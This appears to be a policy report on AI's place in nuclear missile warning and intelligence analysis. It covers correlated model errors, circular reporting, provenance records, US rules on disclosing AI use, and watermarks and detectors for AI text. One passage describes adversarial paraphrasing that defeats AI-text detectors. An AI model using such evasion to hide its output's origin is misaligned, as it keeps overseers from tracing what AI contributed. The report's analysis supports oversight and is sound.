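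The US system triggers an alert only after at least two different and independent sensor systems have detected a threat, according to Saltini and colleagues. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a 2011 document on the procedure, which Strategic Command released with redactions and may since have replaced. The document rates infrared and radar coverage separately, and a system earns a green rating if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area. The gaps in the two systems need not overlap, so up to half of the area could be covered by only one kind of sensor while both ratings are green.

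The same document contains two checks that are easy to confuse with dual phenomenology. "Stereo coverage" means two infrared sensors observe the same plume from different angles. This helps locate the missile, but a heat source that causes a false detection in one infrared sensor may do so in both. "Two action release" requires an operator to act twice before sending a missile report. This prevents accidental reports, but not false reports that the operator believes are true. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second action.

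### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 10,000. A satellite channel and a radar channel each raise an alarm in 99 percent of attacks, and falsely in 0.1 percent of other cases. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on independence. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

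For one alarm, the true-alarm term is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099, and the false-alarm term is 0.001 × 0.9999 = 0.0009999. The probability that the alarm signals a real attack is therefore 0.000099 ÷ 0.0010989, or about 9 percent. The channel is very accurate, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

If the two channels err independently, their probabilities multiply. Both sound an alarm in 98.01 percent of attacks (0.99 × 0.99) and in one in a million cases without an attack (0.001 × 0.001). The true-alarm term becomes 0.00009801 and the false-alarm term 0.0000009999, so when both channels sound an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 99 percent.

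Now suppose the radar channel repeats whatever the satellite channel reports. Both alarm whenever the satellite channel does, so the probabilities are still 0.99 and 0.001, and the answer is still 9 percent. The second alarm adds no evidence, but the officer on duty sees two lights whether or not the channels are independent.

Most real cases fall between these two. A common-cause error is one fault that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong at once. If a tenth of the satellite channel's false alarms have a cause that also trips the radar channel, the chance that both alarm without an attack is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001009. Multiplying this by the 0.9999 probability of no attack gives 0.00010089. The probability of an attack when both channels alarm is then 0.00009801 ÷ (0.00009801 + 0.00010089), or about 49 percent.

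| Share of the satellite channel's false alarms that also trip the radar channel | Chance of an attack after both alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

The first few errors that two warning systems share cause most of the loss in reliability. Even when nine in ten false alarms have separate causes, an alarm from both systems is only about as informative as a coin toss.

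Requiring two confirmations also increases the share of real attacks that go unconfirmed. If each channel independently misses 1 percent of attacks, almost 2 percent will not be confirmed by both.

### How AI can join separate channels

A satellite and a radar rely on different physical signals, but their data passes through software and people before it reaches a commander, and AI can influence that data at any step.

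One supplier might sell software for both warning channels. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Such a filter could improve the channel it serves. But if both channels used filters built on the same model, both might misidentify an unfamiliar space rocket as a missile for the same reason.

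Warning classifiers from two suppliers can still make the same mistake if they are trained on the same data. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so both suppliers may use the same simulated ones. If the simulation leaves out large pieces of satellite debris falling back to Earth, which glow in infrared and also show up on radar, both classifiers could mistake the same debris for an attack.

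A shared fusion layer joins the channels more directly, because its software combines measurements from several sensors into one result. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Fusion can average out noise, keep working when one sensor fails and give an answer sooner. But an officer who reads "launch, 97 percent" can't tell whether the satellite and the radar both detected a launch or whether the radar detected nothing and a strong satellite signal outweighed it.

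Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think this may be happening in China. China has built both the radars and the infrared satellites that dual phenomenology needs, but Chinese military researchers have published several designs that merge sensor data into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Some analysts there hope AI will reduce false alarms without slowing the response. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards, but they admit that high confidence is difficult because China's early-warning system and nuclear-use thresholds are sensitive subjects.

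In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) argues that as the United States modernizes its systems, fusion software should preserve corroborated indications from independent sensors. He also asks how much weight to give data from large groups of newer satellites that lack nuclear certification. Some sharing between warning systems predates AI. Hayes explains that the control station for the infrared satellites serves both strategic warning and the warning of shorter-range missiles in a theater of war. Theater warning accepts more false reports in exchange for speed, so software that suits one job may not suit the other.

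People can also make separate warning channels dependent on each other. A satellite crew and a radar crew might each ask the same chatbot whether a pattern looks like a known exercise. Both interpretations would then depend on that chatbot, even though the sensors are independent. No public evidence shows that warning crews do this, but an inspector who checked only the sensor software would miss it.

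AI can also undo the benefit of two sensors without affecting either one. In the calculation above, the 1 in 10,000 is the staff's estimate before any alarm, which rests partly on intelligence reports. Suppose an AI-written summary wrongly describes a rival's missile brigade as leaving its garrison, and the staff raise their estimate to 1 in 100. A single alarm now gives a probability of 0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 0.00099), or about 91 percent instead of 9. If the alarm is false, the mistaken summary has raised the staff's confidence in it nearly as much as an alarm from a second sensor would have.

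### How often models make the same mistake

The obvious remedy is to use different models. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much this helps, and most of the results are discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

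Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes, with k for the number of models and φ for the average correlation:

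k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding models doesn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.391 even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Human panels were worth 5.8 votes on the same measure, though the test favors humans because it defines the human majority as correct. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 percent for nine independent judges of the same quality.

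Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), while a statistical model fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3 percent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. In the same study, a varied group of models still beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality. Asking one model again is a particularly weak check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests that put each question to a model 50 times. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question matched, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time.

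*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), the work closest to intelligence assessment, tested models from three companies on forecasts of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasters share no flaw. The human figures also come from other research on different questions.

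Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects this research to the alarm example. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The experiment covered 15 models from five families and used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier they rose slightly. The models made so many errors that about half of the shared errors would be expected even with no correlation.

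Warning channels are different because their false alarms are so rare. With both false-alarm rates at 0.1 percent, p₁p₂ is one in a million, so the chance of a double false alarm depends almost entirely on ρ, which here equals the share of false alarms with a common cause. If ρ were 0.36, a double alarm would have a 21 percent chance of being an attack, and if ρ were 0.26, a 27 percent chance. Using different families helps, but a double alarm is still much closer in evidential value to one alarm than to two independent ones.

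These correlations come from text questions, so they apply most to analysts' assistants and least to a classifier that reads radar returns. A command would have to measure the correlations between its own models. Gorbett and colleagues suggest one check that works even when nobody knows the right answer. Staff give each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "the brigade is leaving" and "the brigade is staying". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, the check misses the error because each model's answers are consistent.

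### Counting one report twice

Circular reporting happens when one original claim returns through several channels and analysts take it for separate confirmation. If a rumor on a local news site reaches an embassy cable, an allied service's bulletin and an open-source summary, an analyst who finds all three still has only one source. Many reports from one source have a similar effect. The US commission that examined prewar intelligence on Iraq found in 2005 that nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A Pentagon agency had issued almost 100 reports based on his claims.

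Analysts used to notice some repeated reports because the wording was the same. Language models remove that clue when they translate, summarize or rephrase a report. AI agents can also recirculate information, as when one agent writes a note into an archive and another retrieves it a week later as a source. Without a provenance record showing where each version came from, an analyst may not discover that the versions share an origin.

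Missile warning software already handles the simple version of this problem. The network sends each sensor message over two routes, a fast one and a slower one designed to survive an attack. Hayes describes a function that deletes the late copy so that the center doesn't process it as a second event. This works because the software can recognize a duplicate message, but it would miss a paraphrased one.

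Engineers who combine sensor data call the same mistake double counting. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several causes, such as when two data streams rely on the same map or one already contains measurements from the other. The estimate may be no less accurate, but the software assigns it far too much confidence.

Suppose two stations each estimate a missile's position along a line with a variance (average squared error) of 1 square kilometer. If their errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the two variances. The first station sends its estimate to the second, which correctly calculates 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. The second then sends the combined estimate back, and the first treats it as independent evidence and calculates 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 0.33. Two more messages reduce the figure to 0.2 and then 0.125, although the true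 variance can't be below 0.5 because neither station has taken a new measurement. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this circular reasoning and warns that it can be severe in networks of connected robots.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. Jeffrey Uhlmann, an American computer scientist, developed it in the 1990s. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, the user chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates

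1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × [w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂]

Because the weights add up to 1, the method never counts more than one measurement's worth of evidence. As long as no station understates its own variance, the combined variance does not overstate the precision, however correlated the stations' errors are. For positions in two or three dimensions, matrices replace P₁ and P₂.

The guarantee reduces precision. With two variances of 1, the formula gives 1 for any weight, which is no improvement, while the rule for independent errors gives 0.5. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) shows this with a similar example. The method does better when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one has a variance of 1 from east to west and 4 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. Equal weights give 1.6 in both directions, which is a better overall fix than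 either sensor's own, but the rule for independent errors would give 0.8. Partial knowledge of what the estimates have in common can recover some of the lost precision. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024) describes methods for using that knowledge as an active research area.

A warning officer could apply the same caution by treating two alarms as one when it is unclear whether they are independent. In the example above, the officer would then assume a 9 percent chance of attack when the true figure may be 99 percent. Too much caution gives a robot a less precise estimate of its position, but it could lead a nuclear command to ignore a real attack. The command therefore can't default to the cautious assumption and needs evidence about how independent its channels are.

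That evidence accumulates slowly. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the satellite channel's false alarms also trip the radar channel, staff would need to observe about 300 such false alarms, none of which tripped both. They would have to start the count again if either channel received a new model.

### Whether extra checks make a system safer

Some accident researchers doubt that more channels are safer than fewer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts are tightly coupled and interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless separately then combine. Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as "interdependent and tightly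 coupled", which they give as a reason AI could improve several of them at once. On Perrow's theory, one AI error could also spread through all three.

Scott Sagan tested the theory against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that added safeguards had sometimes created new dangers. In 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's missile-warning radar so that commanders would know if an attack destroyed it. This extra check brought nuclear weapons close to the radar, where an accidental explosion could have looked like the attack the flight was meant to confirm.

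Sagan later added that people may take less care when they know someone else is checking, and that leaders may take bigger risks when they feel well protected. A commander with three AI-assisted warning channels might feel safe allowing less time for questions. On software, the Arms Control Association warns that excessive complexity in nuclear command can create unpredictable failures, and recommends that modernization keep the human layers of the old systems without adding unnecessary functions.

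Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, replied that some complex and dangerous organizations have very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and credited overlapping checks, constant training and a culture in which junior staff may stop an operation. Missile warning has had similar layers of checks. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director during the Cold War contacted sensor sites around the world immediately after a detection, while the Pentagon convened the command posts. Staff did this routinely for foreign launches. Hays notes that the 1979 false alarm led to a threat assessment conference but not to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

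A record of false alarms that ended safely is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of three alarms had a one-in-two chance of ending in disaster, all three would still end safely one time in eight. How the alarms ended is more informative, because in 1979 and 1980 staff checked the warning against sensor data that the fault had not affected. The layers of warning worked because they were independent, and sharing AI across them could remove that independence without changing the number of layers.

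### Where to put the AI

A command that wants some of AI's benefits can keep one warning channel free of AI, use a different model in each channel, or allow AI in only one channel. With two channels, the first and third options are the same. With three or more, the first allows AI in all but one channel, while the third keeps at least two channels free of it.

| Design | What could still make the channels fail together | Main cost |
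|---|---|---|
| One channel free of AI | Causes unrelated to AI, and any AI that reaches the free channel's staff | Running and staffing older methods alongside new ones |
| A different model in each channel | Shared training data, and errors common to most models | Two or more models to buy, test and update |
| AI in one channel only | Causes unrelated to AI | Giving up AI's benefits in every other channel |

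An AI-free channel may be less accurate than an AI channel and still make double alarms more reliable, if its errors are independent. If the AI channel's false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent, the AI-free channel's is 1 percent, and their errors are fully independent, both alarm falsely in 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of cases, and a double alarm is 91 percent likely to be an attack. If both channels had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent but shared a tenth of their false alarms, that likelihood would be only 49 percent. The AI-free channel's false-alarm rate could rise to about 10 percent before the two designs were equally reliable.

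This assumes that the older channel still detects 99 percent of attacks, and that rate may fall. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers have much weaker infrared signatures than ballistic missiles. If only a trained classifier can find a target in the data, a rule requiring AI-free confirmation would leave a real attack unconfirmed. A command could accept that risk for nuclear retaliation while still letting the AI channel alert air defenses, where a false alarm does less harm.

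Using a different model in each channel makes sense where no AI-free method is good enough, and in intelligence work where staff will use AI anyway. Chen's result suggests that this is better than using one model everywhere, but agreement between the channels should not count as full confirmation until the command has measured how often the models fail together.

The case for keeping one channel for confirming a nuclear attack free of AI is strong, provided its crew also work without AI. They should not use a chatbot to interpret an ambiguous return, and they should record their judgment before they hear the AI channel's result, since an officer who expects missiles is more likely to see them. The command can still run fusion software if it displays the satellite, radar and fused assessments separately. Richter and Tom would treat separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that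 a state takes dual phenomenology seriously. The fused assessment can inform the officer's judgment, but it doesn't count as a third confirmation because it rests on the same two sensors.

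## Recording and marking what AI contributed

An officer who receives two matching reports can count them as separate confirmation only after learning where each came from. That information should be in their provenance, the record of where information originated and what people and machines did to it on the way. If nobody kept that record, staff have to reconstruct it, as officials did with the report about the Chinese ship.

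### What a provenance record holds

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for such records in 2013. The format is called PROV, and Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, set out its data model. The documentation for prov, a software library that writes these records, explains the three kinds of thing they contain:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a photograph, a file or a report.
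- An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on entities. Running a program and editing a document are both activities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. This is broader than "AI agent", because a person, an organization or a simple image classifier can be an agent in PROV.

Links join these together. An activity used one entity and generated another, an agent was associated with the activity, and one agent acted on behalf of another. As an invented example, take the claim that a rival's missile launchers have left their garrison. Its record might look like this:

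| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Satellite photograph | Collection | Nothing earlier | Satellite operators |
| 2. Tag: "missile launcher, 0.6" | Image classification | 1 | Classifier, version 4.2, for the imagery office |
| 3. Imagery report | Writing | 2 | Analyst A |
| 4. Summary | Summarizing | 3 and 39 other reports | Language model, for Analyst B |
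| 5. Daily assessment | Editing | 4 | Analyst B |
| 6. Briefing | Speaking | 5 | Officer C |

Three people put their names to this claim, but none of them looked at the photograph. Analyst A used the tag without opening the image, and Analyst B used the summary without opening the imagery report. An inspector can see both omissions in the third column, and can also use the record to trace the claim back to the score of 0.6, even if the summary left it out.

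Rows 2 and 4 need more detail than the table has room for. Checking the language model's work requires the model's version, the instruction it received, the documents it read and its unedited output. The software around the model should log these, because a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. An AI agent could add dozens of rows, more than an analyst would write by hand.

A link marked "used" doesn't prove that an input influenced the output. The summarizer used 40 reports, but its sentence about the launchers may have come from only one. PROV therefore has a separate link, "was derived from", for cases where one entity shaped another. A command that records only what each program opened can identify everything AI might have affected, but can't tell which of those things it actually affected.

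A record can also be incomplete. A digital signature can show who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether Analyst A left out a chatbot that was open in another window. Staff could compare the record with the chatbot's logs, but only if the command runs the chatbot.

### Where the record gets lost

When an analyst pastes a paragraph from one document into another, the text loses its record, because the original file's history is not copied with it and the new document names the analyst as its author.

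Summarizing loses the connection between a statement and its source. A summary of 40 reports may list all 40 at the end, but a reader who doubts one sentence would have to search all of them.

Machine translation is easy to overlook because people tend to treat the translated text as the original. An intercepted message might contain a verb that can mean either "may depart" or "will depart". If a program translates it as "will depart", an analyst who doesn't know the language has no reason to suspect that the verb was ambiguous, and will probably cite the intercept without mentioning the program.

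Reformatting helped hide the chatbot's part in the ship report. If a form has no field for AI tools, that information is left out even when the analyst would have gladly supplied it. Printing a page or taking a screenshot also drops any information stored in the file but not visible on the page.

When officers pass information on aloud, nearly all the detail about what AI contributed is lost. An officer could say "a classifier tagged this photograph and nobody has checked it" in about five seconds, but only if they know it. By the sixth row of the table, Officer C has read only the daily assessment.

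The simplest protection is to give each claim a short identifier and keep the full record elsewhere. The identifier can survive being copied, printed or put on a briefing slide, and anyone with access can use it to look up the record. US intelligence agencies already have something similar. Under the sourcing directive described below, an agency that removes secret details from a citation may keep the source's identifier, because the identifier is unclassified. Identifiers would not help a president with six minutes to decide, but they could help the staff who check the briefing beforehand.

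### What American sourcing rules require

Two directives from January 2015 govern how American intelligence analysts describe their sources. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets general standards and requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. ICD 206 covers citations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, still lists both in its *Intelligence Community Directives*.

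ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote identifies who produced the source, when, and how to find it. A source descriptor explains anything that affects the source's credibility, such as its age or possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement on which sources matter most and which ones truly corroborate each other. An analyst who wrote that statement carefully would probably notice circular reporting.

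ICD 206 predates chatbots, but it defines a source broadly enough to include a chatbot's answer: any parcel of data that contributes to or affects the basis for analysis. However, under the directive, analysts should also cite the most original source that presents the information in a suitable form. If a chatbot finds a diplomatic cable, the analyst should therefore cite the cable. This helps readers judge whether the cable supports the claim, but it leaves no record that a program chose this cable over others.

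The same rule could have caught the error about the ship, because the analyst would have had to cite an original document that identified the cargo as nuclear components. If the chatbot had inferred or invented the identification, no such document would have existed. But it is unclear whether the directive applied. It covers only the types of analytic product that agencies have designated. Special Operations Command is also not itself a member of the intelligence community, although the Pentagon can impose the same standards on its commands.

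Other limits matter more in a crisis. If there is no time to add the sources, an agency may send the product without them and reissue it with them within 30 days, but a decision to launch on warning would be over in half an hour. For short-lived sources such as chat transcripts, the agency must keep a record for at least one year, or up to five if the product's judgments are meant to stay valid that long. But a target entry can remain in use for longer than that, as the one for the school in Minab did.

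A narrower standard, ICS 206-01, covers publicly and commercially available information. ODNI updated it partly because AI was becoming more useful, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. Pangea Research explains in a guide for open-source analysts that the standard tells them how to document their use of an AI tool, which neither of the 2015 directives does. But the standard is about open sources, so an analyst who runs classified intercepts through a chatbot can't rely on it alone.

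The US Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, would have required the Director of National Intelligence to report on whether ICDs 203 and 206 give analysts enough guidance on disclosing AI use, and either explain why the guidance is sufficient or provide a timetable for updating the directives. The bill containing this section is defunct.

### Rules about warning the reader

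Sourcing rules let readers see what a judgment is based on. Other rules require agencies to disclose when AI produced a judgment, and the status of those rules changed in 2026.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from disseminating reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" unless they included warnings that let readers recognize this. It also classed using AI alone to produce finished intelligence as "high-impact", so agencies had to assess the risks of this use, test it and include it in an annual inventory.

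The word "solely" made the prohibition easy to avoid. An analyst who added one sentence from a human source to ten pages of AI output could argue that no warning was needed. The framework also covered only AI used as part of a national security system, so it might not have applied to a commercial chatbot on an ordinary network.

President Trump rescinded the underlying memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no rule about warning readers. It gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, either of which could include such a rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails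 on AI* that the new memorandum provides no framework like the old one. In July, the intelligence community's public page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the 2024 document.

The ship report circulated in the spring, when the prohibition was probably still in force. Officials had to find out for themselves that AI had generated the report, which suggests that it carried no warning. The rule may not have applied, perhaps because the analyst's contribution meant the report wasn't "solely" AI. Otherwise, the analyst either broke the rule or had never heard of it. Restoring the same wording would therefore be a weak response.

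ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has a much better rule. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced by" the intelligence community's AI. The directive also requires agencies to register their models in a central inventory and, as far as practicable, to preserve traceability between an AI system's inputs and outputs. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings.

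Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security, and those reasons could apply to much of what reaches a nuclear commander. The directive also excludes free public tools that staff use unmodified, on public terms and within the law. Even if the ship report came from such a tool, entering secret intercepts into it would presumably have broken the rules, so the exclusion would not apply.

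It is also unclear whether ICD 505 is still in force. It probably is, because it rests on the National Security Act and other laws that the president did not rescind. But it was written to advance NSM-25 and takes its risk rules from the 2024 framework, and the new memorandum requires agencies to revise conflicting policies. Anyone relying on the notice requirement should ask ODNI for the current text.

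The Pentagon has kept its principle that military AI must be "traceable", as Schuler notes. The principle, adopted in 2020, mainly concerns the AI systems themselves rather than the reports that use their output. It calls for staff who understand the technology, and for methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. A chatbot could meet that standard even if its answers spread through reports that don't mark them as AI-generated.

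Congress has so far made no rule in response to the ship report, but three senators have written a letter. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and defense spending committees, asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. The senators criticized the revocation of NSM-25 and asked whether other failures had gone undisclosed. They also wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can ensure that, just as none can rule out human errors. A requirement to disclose what AI did would be less ambitious, but an inspector could check whether it had been met.

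A House committee approved an intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 20 July, two months before CNN's story, so the bill was not a reaction to the public reports about the ship. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) describes it as combining more investment in AI with wider oversight powers.

A year earlier, Shanahan proposed a stricter rule that would require disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments behind nuclear options. Those assessments can draw on ordinary intelligence reports, and planners can't disclose AI use that the offices producing those reports didn't record. His rule would therefore only work if offices with no nuclear duties also kept records.

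| Rule or proposal | When readers must learn about AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 206 | Only if the analyst cites an AI output as a source | In force |
| 2024 framework | When a report rests solely on AI outputs | Rescinded in June |
| ICD 505 | When AI produced or substantially influenced the data | Probably in force, subject to revision |
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | No specific duty to tell readers | In force |
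| Shanahan's proposal | After any use of generative AI, in assessments behind nuclear options | Proposal |

### How one agency marks its products

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, uses a separate standard template for intelligence products made entirely by machine, the easiest case to mark. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced in June 2025 that the agency had begun sending out these products, and said that "no human hands" take part in producing or distributing them.

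A separate template is a sensible choice because it is part of the page and doesn't depend on hidden data in the file. It would have met the 2024 framework's requirement exactly, since these products are based solely on AI. But if an analyst copies one line from a machine-made product into an ordinary assessment, the assessment still looks like any other. Most reports are likely to be mixtures of this kind, and a template that can only mark a report as "machine" or "human" can't describe them.

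### Recovering AI's part without a record

If nobody recorded AI's contribution, an investigator can look for traces of it in the text or image with three techniques. Each depends on conditions that intelligence work often doesn't meet.

A watermark is a pattern that a model's developer builds into its output. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red" at each step, and the model slightly favors green words. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can count the green words. About half the words in ordinary writing will be green. If 130 words out of 200 are green, the text is almost certainly watermarked, because chance would produce that many less than once in 50,000 texts.

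If someone paraphrases the text and destroys two-thirds of the pattern, the count falls to about 110. Chance alone would produce a count at least that high about 9 percent of the time, so the watermark no longer proves anything. Short texts are also a problem. A 20-word message with the same share of green words as the original would have 13, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 13 percent of the time.

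Google watermarks text from its Gemini models with a related method called SynthID. Google warns that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens the watermark, and that the method works less well on factual answers, where the model has fewer ways to word a sentence. Intelligence reports are mostly factual, and staff routinely rewrite and translate them. Whether the version of Gemini on GenAI.mil adds a watermark is not public. Watermarks also can't identify text from models that don't add them, including many that an adversary could run.

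Content credentials are signed provenance records attached to an image, video or document. They can show which camera or program made a file and what edits followed, and the signature makes tampering evident. But they are easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file with no credentials, and many websites strip them from uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with credentials to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that the video wasn't real. An intelligence agency could configure the software on its own network to preserve credentials, but its open-source collectors would still receive files that had lost them.

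AI-text detectors are classifiers trained to recognize typical machine wording, and they need no cooperation from the model's developer. The best have improved greatly. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors and found that the commercial ones outperformed an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had near-zero rates of false positives and false negatives, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that other software had altered to seem human. Because accuracy varies by product, a claim that "a detector found no AI" means little without the detector's name and error rates.

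Paraphrasing can still defeat many detectors of AI-written text. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues used a detector to guide a language model toward human-looking wording as it paraphrased AI text. With detectors set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written text, the share of AI texts they caught fell by an average of 88 percent. Two detectors caught more of the AI text after ordinary paraphrasing by a model, presumably because the paraphrase was also machine-written. An analyst in a hurry is unlikely to disguise a report this carefully, but a hostile intelligence service planting false documents might.

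None of these studies used classified reports, which have their own clipped style and set phrases. Before trusting a detector, an agency would need to test it on the agency's own archive, preferably on reports from before 2022, because few analysts could have used a language model to write them.

AI-text detectors examine wording, so even a perfect one could not show whether AI contributed to a report's conclusions. It would miss a chatbot's conclusion that an analyst had rewritten in their own words, and it might flag a report whose conclusion the analyst reached alone but whose grammar a chatbot had corrected. The second case is probably common in the Pentagon, and investigators would learn very little from a flag on every polished report.

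A command can search more effectively afterward if it has kept its chatbots' outputs. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that the operator of a language model can store its outputs and search them for close matches in meaning to a suspect text. This method caught between 80 and 97 percent of paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones. A command that stored every answer from its own chatbots, along with the question that prompted it, could check a doubtful report the same way and see what the analyst had asked. The search would not find text that the analyst had taken from a commercial chatbot on a phone.

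### Whether AI decided anything

The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* says intelligence agencies have yet to settle how analysts should distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgment. A label with only the words "AI used" doesn't help, because AI may have corrected the spelling, translated a message, picked which messages the analyst read, or supplied the central claim. Spelling corrections rarely matter, but a central claim supplied by AI may be the only reason anyone is considering action.

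One way to measure the difference is to ask how the conclusion would change without the AI items. Suppose staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's missile brigade is preparing to leave its garrison, which is odds of 1 to 9. Four pieces of evidence then arrive. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

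- A human source reports that leave has been canceled: 2.
- An AI translation of an intercepted message mentions departure: 2.
- An AI tag on a satellite photograph marks a fuel truck: 1.5.
- A chatbot infers from supply records that the brigade is about to move: 9.

If the items are independent, staff multiply the prior odds by all four ratios:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 9 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 equal a probability of 6 ÷ (1 + 6), or about 86 percent. Removing items and repeating the calculation shows how much the probability depends on them.

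| Evidence kept | Odds in favor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All four items | 6 | 86% |
| All except the chatbot's inference | 0.67 | 40% |
| All except the translation and the tag | 2 | 67% |
| Only the human source | 0.22 | 18% |

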